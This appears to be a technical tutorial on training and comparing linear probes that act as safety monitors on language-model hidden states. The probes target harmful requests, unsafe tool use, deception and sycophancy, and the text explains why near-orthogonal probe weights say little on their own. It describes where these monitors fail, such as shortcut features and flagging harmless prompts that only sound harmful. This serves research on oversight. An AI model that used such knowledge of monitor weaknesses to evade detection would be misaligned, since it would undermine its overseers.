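# Comparing linear probes for harmful requests and risk in language models: what near-orthogonal weight vectors imply

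## Linear probes, their weight vectors and the angle between them

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. Training changes only the probe. Given labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests, a probe can learn to tell the two apart from the model's internal state alone, which makes it a candidate for a safety monitor that needs little compute. Its weights form a vector in the same space as those internal states, so any two probes for the same model and layer have an angle between them. Researchers who train one probe per kind of harm often find that each probe works well and that the weight vectors are nearly orthogonal. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) reports this for harmful content and unsafe tool use. The angle alone does not show whether such probes detect different things.

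### Hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector per token position, called the hidden state. Each model's hidden states have a fixed length, which is 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers, and 8,192 in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. A request of 500 tokens therefore produces 18,000 hidden states in Qwen3-4B.

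A probe needs one vector per example, so the researcher has to pick a layer and reduce the vectors at all positions to one. Jiao and Anderson consider either taking the state at the last token or averaging the states over all positions. The last token has the advantage that its state depends on the entire text, since information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones.

### The probe and its decision boundary

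Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers at many points in a network, instruments with parameters of their own that leave the network undisturbed. For a distinction between two classes, the probe takes a hidden state x with d coordinates and computes the score

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

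where w is the weight vector and b, the bias, is a single number. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) then turns the score into a probability of the positive class, here "harmful". A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12.

Training adjusts w and b to assign high probability to the correct labels, usually with a penalty on long weight vectors. Alain and Bengio note that this problem is convex, so local minima are not a concern. They warn, however, that a probe with too many features may overfit by memorising its training set, which makes its measurements meaningless. A few hundred examples with several thousand coordinates each come close to that situation, so accuracy should be measured on examples outside the training set.

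The decision boundary is the set of states with score 0, where the probe assigns both classes equal probability. It is a plane in three dimensions and a hyperplane in thousands. Any two points x and x′ on the boundary satisfy w·x + b = 0 and w·x′ + b = 0. Subtracting gives w·(x − x′) = 0, so w is perpendicular to the boundary. The score changes fastest along w and stays constant in directions perpendicular to it. Changing b alone shifts the boundary without rotating it. Doubling both w and b leaves the boundary in place but makes the probabilities more extreme.

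### Measuring accuracy

Accuracy depends on the threshold and on how common each class is. Many papers therefore report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and chance gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) analyse probes using a formula for AUROC that holds when each class's scores are normally distributed. The formula is AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the gap between the two classes' mean scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a class.

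A stricter measure is often more useful for a monitor. It is the share of harmful examples that score above the threshold (the true-positive rate) when the threshold is set so that only a fixed share of harmless examples, say 1%, score above it (the false-positive rate). This measure matters a great deal for a service that handles mostly harmless requests, because even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms.

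### Cosine and angle

The cosine similarity of two weight vectors u and v is

cos θ = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where θ is the angle between them and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Length and bias drop out and only direction counts. The square of the cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, and it falls off quickly.

| Cosine | Angle | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 30° | 0.75 |
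| 0.5 | 60° | 0.25 |
| 0.24 | 76° | 0.06 |
| 0 | 90° | 0 |

Negative cosines correspond to angles above 90°. Two probes whose weight vectors have a cosine of −1 point in opposite directions, which makes them very closely related, unlike probes with a cosine of 0.

### An example in three dimensions

In a toy model, each hidden state has three coordinates. The first rises with harmful wording. The second rises when an agent does something the user did not authorise, such as paying an invoice it was asked to review. The third tracks an irrelevant property, such as text length. Safe examples average (0, 0, 0), harmful requests (3, 0, 0) and unsafe tool use (0, 3, 0). Within each class, every coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 1.

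Two probes trained on finite samples might end up with these weights, each with a bias of −1.5:

- harmful requests: w_H = (1, 0.1, 0.2)
- unsafe tool use: w_T = (−0.1, 1, 0.2)

A request for a phishing email with hidden state (2.8, 0.2, −0.5) scores 1.22 on the harmful-request probe, a probability of 0.77, and −1.68 on the tool-use probe, a probability of 0.16. An unauthorised payment with hidden state (0.1, 3.2, 0.4) has a probability of 0.27 on the harmful-request probe and 0.85 on the tool-use probe.

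Each probe has an SNR of 2.93 on its own task, which gives an AUROC of 0.98 and an accuracy of 93% when the classes are equally common. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate is 73%, so each probe misses more than a quarter of the harmful cases despite its excellent AUROC. The dot product of the weight vectors is −0.1 + 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.04 and the product of their lengths is 1.05, so the cosine is 0.04 and the angle is 88°. On the other task's examples, the probes do little better or worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.58 for the harmful-request probe and 0.42 for the tool-use probe. The angle and the information agree here only because the example was built that way.

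### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a language model encodes concepts as directions, so that a hidden state is roughly a sum of concept vectors, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present in the text. Many researchers also take the hypothesis to mean that a linear probe can recover each concept from that sum.

If concepts are directions and each probe finds a direction, a probe's weight vector can be read as the concept itself. On this reading, parallel vectors represent the same concept and perpendicular vectors represent unrelated ones. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reason along these lines in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct on seven datasets and found that most pairs of weight vectors had cosines below 0.5. They called these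 pairs near-orthogonal and concluded that truthfulness has a different geometry in each domain. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, so "near-orthogonal" is a loose description. Their conclusion also rests on a second finding, that probes with more similar weights did better on each other's tasks (a correlation of 0.59).

A probe's weights and the model's vector for a concept are different objects, which is why *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into its two claims. Suppose a model represents "cat" by the vector (1, 0) and "happy" by (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. A probe that responds to "cat" and ignores "happy" needs the weights (1, −0.75), and one that does the reverse needs (0, 1.25). Both work perfectly, and their cosine is −0.6. Each probe has to be perpendicular to the other concept's vector, but the two probes need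 not be perpendicular to each other. Garg and colleagues prove that probes for different features can even point in nearly the same direction. They also show that this cannot happen when all the vectors have lengths close to 1, so the common picture is right under that extra condition. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) points out that, in practice, probe weights also cancel noise and in general do not point along the difference between the classes.

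A second difficulty is that the cosine depends on the coordinates used for the hidden states. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that a cosine requires a choice of inner product, which defines lengths and angles, and that the usual formulations of the linear representation hypothesis do not supply one. If we divide the third coordinate of every hidden state in the toy example by ten and multiply the third weight of each probe by ten, every score stays the same, but the weight vectors become (1, 0.1, 2) and (−0.1, 1, 2), and their cosine rises from 0.04 to 0.80.

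The angle between probes can still be informative. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) calls it surprising that Euclidean geometry sometimes reflects meaning reasonably well, since the training objective does not determine the inner product. An angle is perhaps best treated as a clue that needs further tests.

### Four explanations of a near-zero cosine

When two accurate probes have a cosine near 0, at least four explanations are possible, and several may be true of the same pair.

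The tasks may use different information, as in the toy example. Azizian and colleagues found some support for this in their setting. They trained a second set of probes with a penalty that drives most weights to exactly zero, and for most pairs of tasks fewer than 15% of the remaining coordinates overlapped. For TriviaQA and NQ, two collections of factual questions, the overlap was more than 30%, and probes transferred well between them. But this kind of penalty tends to keep one of several redundant coordinates and discard the rest, so two probes can use different coordinates that carry the same information.

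The weights may also be noisy. Two probes trained for the same task on different samples will have different weights, and in thousands of dimensions their random errors are almost perpendicular to each other. If these errors make up half of each vector's squared length, two probes with the same true direction will have a cosine of about 0.5 instead of 1, and more noise lowers it further. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, estimate that their data effectively fill fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions in Llama-3.3-70B. Weights in the remaining dimensions hardly affect any score but still count fully in the cosine.

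A third possibility is that training found different but equally good directions for the two probes. If both kinds of unsafe example in the toy data instead average (3, 3, 0), w_H and w_T still have a cosine of 0.04, but w_H now reaches an AUROC of 0.99 and w_T 0.97 on either kind. With plenty of data and the usual penalty, training would have spread the weight over both coordinates and the two probes would have pointed in nearly the same direction, so the example shows that this can happen, not that it is common. Real models do have the necessary redundancy. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on several kinds of true and false statement together, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another, and repeated this. The first five directions were exactly perpendicular by construction, and each classified statements well in all the domains. They therefore consider it a mistake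 to infer separate concepts of truth from dissimilar probes.

Finally, each probe may have learned a shortcut in its own dataset. If the harmful requests in one dataset are mostly questions and the unsafe agent records in the other are mostly long, the cosine compares punctuation with length. Held-out examples from the same datasets will not expose this, because they contain the same shortcut. For example, Ying and colleagues instructed a model to play a dishonest person, so that true statements counted as lies. A probe trained on this set was almost perfect on held-out examples from it, but its AUROC on ordinary true and false statements was about 0.28. It ranked them backwards, as one would expect if it had learned factual truth rather than honesty. Matched controls can rule out particular shortcuts. When Jiao and Anderson removed information from the description of a tool that the agent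 never called, the performance of their tool-use direction fell to near chance, so the direction was not merely detecting a shorter description.

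## Training probes whose weights can be compared

The cosine between two weight vectors depends on how the probes were trained as well as on the tasks. If a harmful-request probe uses layer 12 and a tool-use probe uses layer 20, or if one averages over tokens and the other does not, that mismatch alone can produce a low cosine. Comparing weights therefore requires training every probe with the same procedure and changing only the examples. This procedure may work slightly less well for each task than one tuned to it, but that is usually acceptable when the aim is to compare probes rather than deploy them.

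### Labels and the safe class

A probe learns a contrast between two classes, so the safe examples define the task as much as the harmful ones do. "Harmful" may describe a request, a model's answer or an agent's action, and annotators may judge harm by topic, intent or likely consequences. If one dataset labels requests by topic and another labels actions by consequences, probes trained on them will differ even where the datasets cover the same harms.

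The choice of safe examples can greatly change how well a probe appears to perform. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for four base models on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which both classes contain alarming words. "How can I kill a Python process?" is one of the safe prompts. Tsatsos then tested the same probes on the same toxic prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench, with two different safe classes. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.944 when the safe class was everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The four base-model probes had AUROCs of only 0.669 to 0.840 when the safe class was OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign.

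The safe class also enters the weights directly. Let h be the mean hidden state of the harmful examples, and let s and s′ be the means of two possible safe classes. Then

h − s′ = (h − s) + (s − s′).

Replacing one task's safe examples with the other's shifts the mean-difference direction by the full difference between the two sets' means, including any difference due to length, format or topic. Safe examples should therefore match the harmful ones in length, format and topic, and do so about equally well in every task. Using the same safe examples for both tasks removes the difference between the safe sets, but it also affects the cosine, as the next section explains.

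Matching may mean adding difficult cases on purpose. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes to detect sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false claim. In 29% of their negative examples, the model agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that detects mere agreement should misclassify those examples. But Bajwa and Poesio did not measure AUROC separately on these cases, and they acknowledge that their sycophancy results may partly reflect agreement.

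### Layer

Each layer of these models adds its output to a running sum, so the hidden state keeps the same coordinates from one layer to the next. We can therefore compute the cosine between directions from different layers and measure how quickly the direction for one concept changes across layers.

In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) compared directions across the layers of four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. At every layer, they computed the mean difference between social media posts about self-harm and control posts, using the last token of each post and two datasets. Directions from adjacent layers had average cosines of 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the model and dataset. Between the first and last thirds of the layers, the averages were 0.14 to 0.38, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. The posts, labels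 and estimator were the same at every layer. A cosine of 0.2 between a self-harm probe from an early layer and a violence probe from a late one would therefore be weak evidence about how the model's representations of self-harm and violence are related.

The mismatch arises easily because researchers often pick the most accurate layer for each task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 for deception, 20 for high-stakes situations and 19 for sycophancy. This suits their purpose of comparing several probes for the same behaviour, but it would not suit a comparison of deception with sycophancy. The best layer can also depend on the estimator, even for one task. In Llama 3.2-3B, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found that the mean-difference direction separated the classes in one dataset best at layer 14, relative to the spread within classes, while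 the AUROC of logistic regression kept rising until layer 27.

Using the same layer for all tasks may reduce accuracy only slightly. When Tsatsos replaced the layers chosen separately in each round of testing with one fixed layer per model, the AUROCs of the base-model probes on XSTest changed by less than 0.02. This test was rather easy, because the fixed layer was the median of the chosen ones. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted harm directions at every layer of 12 small models from four families. In three families, AUROC exceeded 0.92 from the early layers onwards. In the fourth, Qwen2.5, it fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20.

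Accuracy is therefore often too similar across layers to determine which one to use, even though the probe's direction changes considerably between them. One reasonable rule is to choose the layer with the highest average validation AUROC over all tasks, then repeat the comparison at several other layers. If the cosine between two tasks is low at one layer and moderate at neighbouring layers, the researcher should report the whole range.

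### Token position and pooling

Researchers can use the state at the last token, average the states over positions, or max-pool them, which takes the largest value of each coordinate over all positions. These maxima may come from different tokens, so the max-pooled vector may not resemble any state the model computed.

Llorente-Saguer measured how much the pooling method changes a harm direction in four instruction-tuned models, fitting each direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. One set of directions came from max-pooling over the prompt, the other from the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message and marks where the answer begins. At the same layer, the two directions were about 73° apart on average (a cosine of roughly 0.3), ranging from 63° in Gemma-3 to 78° in Qwen2.5. Each direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts when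 applied to vectors from the other pooling method, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99.

The estimators also differed slightly, because only the last-token direction was a plain mean difference. But in a separate comparison with identical pooling, the two estimators gave directions only 9° apart on average, so pooling probably accounts for most of the 73°. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two directions reflect the same feature or separate ones. The state just before the answer may, for instance, contain more information about whether the model will refuse. Either way, two accurate detectors for the same label, model and layer can be nearly orthogonal, which is reason enough not to mix pooling methods when comparing tasks.

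As with layers, the best choice between using the last token and averaging over tokens may differ from task to task. Bajwa and Poesio tested mean-difference probes for sycophancy on a new dataset and obtained an AUROC of 0.879 with the last token and 0.802 with averaging. For high-stakes situations the order reversed, with 0.687 for the last token and 0.737 for averaging. They attribute this to the data. A sycophantic answer in their dataset differs from a candid one mainly in its final word, whereas evidence that a situation is high-stakes can appear anywhere in a conversation. A researcher who uses the better method for each behaviour gains a few points of AUROC but can no longer interpret the cosine between the two probes' weight vectors.

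Averaging has a convenient property for linear probes. The score of the average state equals the average of the scores at each position,

w·(x₁ + … + x_T)/T + b = [(w·x₁ + b) + … + (w·x_T + b)]/T,

so the researcher can see which tokens raised the score. Max-pooling and learned weightings of the tokens do not have this property in general.

The input format has to match too. Llorente-Saguer compared last-token directions for raw prompts with those for prompts inside the chat template. At a 1% false-positive rate, the average true-positive rate was 0.69 for raw prompts and 0.91 with the template. Agent records complicate this, because the last token of a record might belong to a tool's output, while the last token of a request belongs to the user. One solution is to put both kinds of example in the same template and take the state at the marker that opens the model's next turn.

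### Standardisation and coordinates

The coordinates of a hidden state vary on very different scales. Before training, researchers therefore often standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean m_j over the training examples and dividing by its standard deviation σ_j:

z_j = (x_j − m_j)/σ_j.

A probe trained on z has weights v and a bias c. Writing out its score in terms of the original hidden state gives

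v·z + c = Σ_j v_j(x_j − m_j)/σ_j + c = Σ_j (v_j/σ_j)x_j + (c − Σ_j v_j m_j/σ_j).

The same probe has weights w_j = v_j/σ_j in the original coordinates. As in the earlier toy example, the weight vector's direction changes but the scores don't. Two tasks with separate training sets have different standard deviations, so their probes' standardised weights are in different coordinate systems.

Two probes can have the same standardised weights but very different raw weights. Suppose both have standardised weights (1, 1), so the cosine between these is 1, and the standard deviations are (10, 1) in the first task's data and (1, 10) in the second's. Dividing each weight by its standard deviation gives raw weights of (0.1, 1) for the first probe and (1, 0.1) for the second. Their dot product is 0.2 and the product of their lengths is 1.01, so the raw cosine is 0.20, an angle of 79°. On the same hidden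 state, the first probe gives the second coordinate ten times as much weight as the first, and the second probe does the reverse.

We can also compare the probes in shared coordinates other than the raw ones. If we rescale both probes using the first task's standard deviations, the weights become (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), with a cosine of 0.71. Of the three cosines for this pair of probes, only the value of 1 is a mistake, because it compares vectors in different units. The other two are valid but measure different things, so a paper should state which coordinates it used.

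Rescaling has opposite effects on mean-difference directions and probe weights. Dividing a coordinate by 10 shrinks the difference between the class means in that coordinate but increases a probe's weight on it. Coordinates with very large values therefore tend to dominate raw mean differences. Tsatsos encountered this when comparing a base model with a successor that developers had trained on another model's output. In raw coordinates, the cosine between the two models' mean-difference directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across eight overlapping training sets. When Tsatsos divided both models' states by the base model's standard deviations, the average cosine was 0.820, with a 95% interval of ±0.007. Standardising each model separately changed the result by at most 0.013 at the chosen layers, but both models had processed the same prompts. Two tasks with different prompts could have much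 less similar standard deviations.

The simplest precaution is to standardize the inputs to every probe with the same means and standard deviations, computed from a pooled sample with equal numbers of examples from each task. This also ensures that the penalty on the weights applies to each input feature on the same scale in every probe, which converting the weights after training cannot do.

### Estimator

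The two most common estimators are the mean-difference direction and logistic regression. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the mean-difference direction is

δ = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ = (1/n₊) Σ x_i over the positive examples and μ₋ = (1/n₋) Σ x_i over the negative ones.

Using δ as the weight vector and −δ·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2 as the bias puts the decision boundary halfway between the two means. This requires no optimisation or choice of settings.

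L2-regularised logistic regression instead finds the w and b that minimise

Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i(w·x_i + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where y_i is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The first term is large when the probe assigns low probability to the correct labels, and the second penalises long weight vectors. The popular software library scikit-learn expresses the strength of the penalty as C = 1/λ, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty.

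The mean difference depends only on the centres of the two classes, while logistic regression uses all the training examples to improve the classification (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). How much the two resulting directions differ depends on the task. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the cosine between them, averaged over layers, was 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more. The two estimators treat the spread of the data differently, for reasons explained in a later section.

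Llorente-Saguer's second estimator directly optimised a smooth approximation to AUROC. The angle between its direction and the mean difference averaged 9° across 12 models but ranged from 1° to 25°. The optimisation started from the mean difference and took at most 300 steps, which may have kept the two directions close.

These comparisons train both estimators on the same examples. When the examples change, logistic regression weights can change much more than the mean difference. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split a dataset's topics in half in twenty different ways and compared the directions fitted to the two halves, after converting all weights to the original coordinates. For English text and last-token states in a model labelled E2B, the agreement was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for logistic regression. With states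 averaged over tokens, it was 0.72 and 0.18, although the uncertainty about this gap was large. Two probes for the same concept in the same model can therefore be nearly orthogonal because they were trained on different topics. The paper fixed the layer and the penalty in advance rather than choosing them for stable probe weights, so other settings might narrow the gap.

Detection accuracy is not enough to choose one estimator as correct. Bajwa and Poesio combined each of the two estimators with each of two pooling methods, and added a fifth probe, an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. The table gives each probe's AUROC on held-out examples from its own dataset, then on data from other sources or domains.

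| Probe | Deception | High-stakes situations | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, last token | 0.948 / 0.696 | 0.885 / 0.687 | 0.976 / 0.879 |
| Mean difference, averaged | 1.000 / 0.679 | 0.962 / 0.737 | 0.928 / 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 / 0.571 | 0.968 / 0.686 | 0.975 / 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, averaged | 1.000 / 0.722 | 0.993 / 0.774 | 0.970 / 0.825 |
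| Logistic regression, attention | 1.000 / 0.685 | 0.996 / 0.755 | 0.974 / 0.861 |

Logistic regression with averaging does best on new data for deception and high-stakes situations, while the mean difference at the last token does best for sycophancy. The three probes with a perfect AUROC on held-out deception examples have AUROCs from 0.679 to 0.722 on other deception data. It therefore seems sensible to report the cosine between weights for both estimators, always using the same estimator for the two tasks being compared.

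### Regularisation

The penalty changes the direction of the weights as well as their length. At the minimum of the logistic regression objective, the weights satisfy

w = (1/λ) Σ_i (1 − p_i) y_i x_i,

where p_i is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label of example i. Every example pulls on the weights in proportion to how unsure the probe is about it.

When λ is very large, the weight vector w is short and, with balanced classes, every p_i is close to 0.5. All examples then count about equally, and w points along the difference between the class means. When λ is very small and a hyperplane can separate the classes, most p_i are close to 0 or 1, so the examples near the boundary determine almost all of w's direction. A few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions are nearly always separable, so a few dozen of them may determine most of the direction of a weakly penalised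 probe. This is probably partly why logistic regression weights are less stable than mean differences.

Using the same C for every task is necessary but does not guarantee the same effective penalty, because the loss is summed over examples and so grows with the dataset, while the penalty does not. With 300 examples for one task and 1,500 for another, the same C penalises the smaller task's weights five times as heavily per example. Training every probe on the same number of examples avoids this.

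The scale of the hidden states matters as well. For standardised inputs the penalty is

(λ/2) Σ_j v_j² = (λ/2) Σ_j σ_j² w_j²,

so the price of a raw weight depends on the standard deviation of its coordinate. If two tasks use different standard deviations, training has penalised their raw weights differently, and converting them afterwards cannot undo this. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* notes this limitation of its own procedure. A shared standardisation removes it.

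Published regularisation settings differ more than their values of C do. Tsatsos used C = 1 on standardised states, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros used C = 1 on states without any normalisation, and Bajwa and Poesio used λ = 10, or C = 0.1, on standardised states. Without normalisation, the same C can regularise two probes by very different amounts. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros report that the raw separation between classes along the mean-difference direction was 3.1 for Llama 3.2-1B on one dataset and 6,767 for Gemma-3-4B on the other. For the two classes' average scores to differ by 5, a weight vector along that direction needs a length of 1.6 in the first case and 0.0007 in the second. With C = 1, the penalties are 1.3 and about 0.0000003, so the second probe is practically unpenalised.

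If cross-validation selects C = 0.01 for one task and C = 10 for another, computing the cosine at several shared values of C is better than comparing the two selected probes.

### Held-out tests

Splitting examples at random often puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. XSTest contains 25 prompts of each type, and each safe type has an unsafe counterpart with the same alarming words. Tsatsos therefore combined related types into eight groups, trained on seven and tested on the eighth, so that neither half of a tested contrast appeared in training. He chose the layer using only the seven training groups. In paired datasets, the two members of a pair should also stay on the same side of the split, since they share most of their wording. AUROCs are not comparable between a task tested on whole held-out groups and one tested on randomly held-out examples.

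A training set large enough for detection can still leave the weights uncertain. Llorente-Saguer found that the accuracy of the mean-difference direction stopped improving at about 50 examples per class. The direction itself may still have been changing as examples were added, since directions far apart can have similar AUROCs. AUROCs near the maximum can also differ little even when detection at low false-positive rates differs substantially. The mean difference and the optimised direction had average AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.982, but at a false-positive rate of 1% their average true-positive rates were 0.71 and 0.80.

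### What high accuracy establishes

If both probes pass such a test with an AUROC of 0.98, then at the chosen layer and with the chosen pooling, a linear boundary separates new examples drawn from the same two collections of text. The result doesn't show which difference between the collections the probe uses, or whether the model uses that difference too.

Harmful and harmless prompts can differ in something as trivial as final punctuation. Every prompt in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, ends with a full stop. Alpaca instructions rarely have final punctuation in Llorente-Saguer's version, where cleaning removed it from only 0.1% of them. A classifier based only on final punctuation has an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting any direction. Otherwise, a last-token probe on raw prompts could learn to recognise the model's hidden state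 at a full stop.

A broader check is to compare the probe with a text-only baseline, a classifier trained on the same examples and labels but with counts of words or short character sequences in place of hidden states. On XSTest, the best text classifier that Tsatsos tried had an AUROC of 0.728, while the probes had 0.878 to 0.931. This advantage of 0.15 to 0.20 suggests that the probes used more than vocabulary. On the independent OR-Bench prompts, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.640, and the probes' advantage was 0.03 to 0.20. For Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage was so small that the uncertainty intervals of the probe and the text classifier overlapped.

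At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, compared with 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of the Alpaca instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. The OR-Bench labels come from automatic moderation, so some of the prompts labelled benign may be harmful, but it seems unlikely that a third of them are.

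If a text-only baseline matches the probe, the probe's performance is not evidence that it detects more than vocabulary. It may still do so, since hidden states may contain both words and meaning. Comparing the weights of two probes requires a separate baseline for each task. If a harmful-request probe beats its baseline by 0.20 and a tool-use probe beats its own by 0.02, the cosine between their weights may compare a direction that represents harm with one that tracks vocabulary.

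An untrained network provides a harsher test. Olmo 3 7B has public checkpoints from throughout its training, including the random initial state. Mean-difference directions for seven kinds of harm, with Alpaca as the safe class, have very high AUROCs on held-out examples even near initialisation, when the model has learned almost nothing about language. A random network still gives every token its own vector, so texts with different words have different hidden states. When a language model paraphrased the test prompts, the AUROCs at early checkpoints fell only from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, and stayed near 1 for violence and privacy.

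When the safe test prompts were copies of the harmful ones that kept the sentence structure but replaced the harmful content, the same directions instead had AUROCs near chance early in training, which rose as the model learned. When the safe prompts were also paraphrased to change their structure, early AUROCs were high again, so probes can use sentence structure as a shortcut, just as they can use vocabulary.

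## Computing the cosine and judging whether it is low

Computing the cosine between two comparable probes takes one line of code, but judging whether it is low requires reference values. A cosine of 0.25 is far higher than two random directions in a model's hidden-state space would have, yet researchers have also found cosines this low between probes trained for the same task. Three useful reference values are the cosine between random directions, the same-task cosine and the random-split null.

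### From weight vectors to a cosine matrix

Once all weight vectors are in the same coordinates, the researcher divides each by its length, so that their dot products are cosines. The researcher also has to make every vector point from safe to harmful, because a difference in how two datasets code their labels can otherwise turn a cosine of 0.6 into −0.6. If w·(μ₊ − μ₋) is negative, multiplying w and b by −1 corrects the direction. Bajwa and Poesio normalised and aligned their directions in this way before comparing the five probes they had trained for each behaviour. Taking absolute values would also avoid the sign problem, but it would hide any real opposition between two probes and raise the average for random directions from 0 to about 0.8/√d.

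For k tasks, we can stack the unit vectors as the rows of a matrix W. The product WWᵀ then contains the cosines for all k(k − 1)/2 pairs of probes. These cosines are not independent, because each probe contributes to k − 1 of them, so one noisy probe lowers all k − 1.

A small matrix limits how low the p-value can be. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) computes a six-by-six cosine matrix at each layer for probes of six moral foundations, which are broad categories of moral concern. It tests whether cosines are higher within two predicted groups of three than between the groups, using all 20 ways of assigning the foundations to two groups as the null distribution. Swapping the two groups doesn't change the difference between within-group and between-group cosines, so every value occurs at least twice and the p-value cannot fall below 2/20 = 0.1, however clear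 the pattern. Eight tasks in two groups of four would allow a p-value as low as 2/70, or about 0.03.

Averaging the whole matrix can also mislead. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed mean-difference directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, from synthetic stories written to express one concept or the other. Within random sets of these directions, the average cosine was only about 0.07. But the sign of each direction depends on which concept comes first in the pair, so positive and negative cosines partly cancel. They estimate that in Qwen3-8B the 1,036 directions amount to 10.3 effective ones. By their formula, the mean squared cosine is the reciprocal of this number, so the root-mean-square cosine is 1/√10.3, or about 0.31. It is therefore better to report the full matrix, or at least the root mean square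 alongside the average.

### Resampling for an interval

A cosine needs an uncertainty interval, which is usually computed with the bootstrap. Tsatsos bootstrapped AUROC on the OR-Bench prompts by keeping the probes fixed, drawing 1,000 test sets from the original prompts with replacement, and reporting the range of the middle 950 values. For a cosine, the weights are uncertain, so each draw has to resample the training examples and retrain both probes. If the data contain matched pairs or paraphrases, each draw should sample whole groups, since near-copies do not add independent information.

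Each bootstrap draw omits about 37% of the examples and repeats some of the rest, so the retrained probes are noisier than the originals and their cosine tends to be closer to zero. The spread of the bootstrap cosines is therefore more informative than their centre.

Tsatsos points out that any two of his eight cross-validation folds share six of their seven training groups, so their results are correlated and an interval based on them is too narrow, by an amount that nobody can estimate from a single dataset. Cosines from repeated random halves of one dataset have the same problem, because repetition averages out the variation between splits but adds no new examples.

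### Random directions

Suppose u and v are independent random unit vectors in d dimensions. All directions are equally likely, so we can rotate the space until u lies along the first axis, and the cosine is then the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and have the same mean, so the mean squared cosine is 1/d. The mean cosine is 0 by symmetry, so the standard deviation is 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this result for text embeddings with 384 dimensions, where one standard deviation is 0.051, or 2.9° either side of a right angle.

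| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | In degrees around 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 5.7° |
| 384 | 0.051 | 2.9° |
| 2,560 | 0.020 | 1.1° |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.9° |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.6° |

About 95% of random cosines lie within two standard deviations of zero, which is ±0.03 at 4,096 dimensions. This range assumes that probes are equally likely to point in any direction. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively fill fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. If weight vectors were confined to 100 dimensions, random cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and values up to 0.2 would be unremarkable. Real weight vectors probably fall somewhere between the two cases, depending on the estimator and the penalty. The covariance-weighted cosine, explained in a later section, deals with this more directly. One practical way to find the right scale is to shuffle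 the labels within each task, retrain the probes many times and record their cosines.

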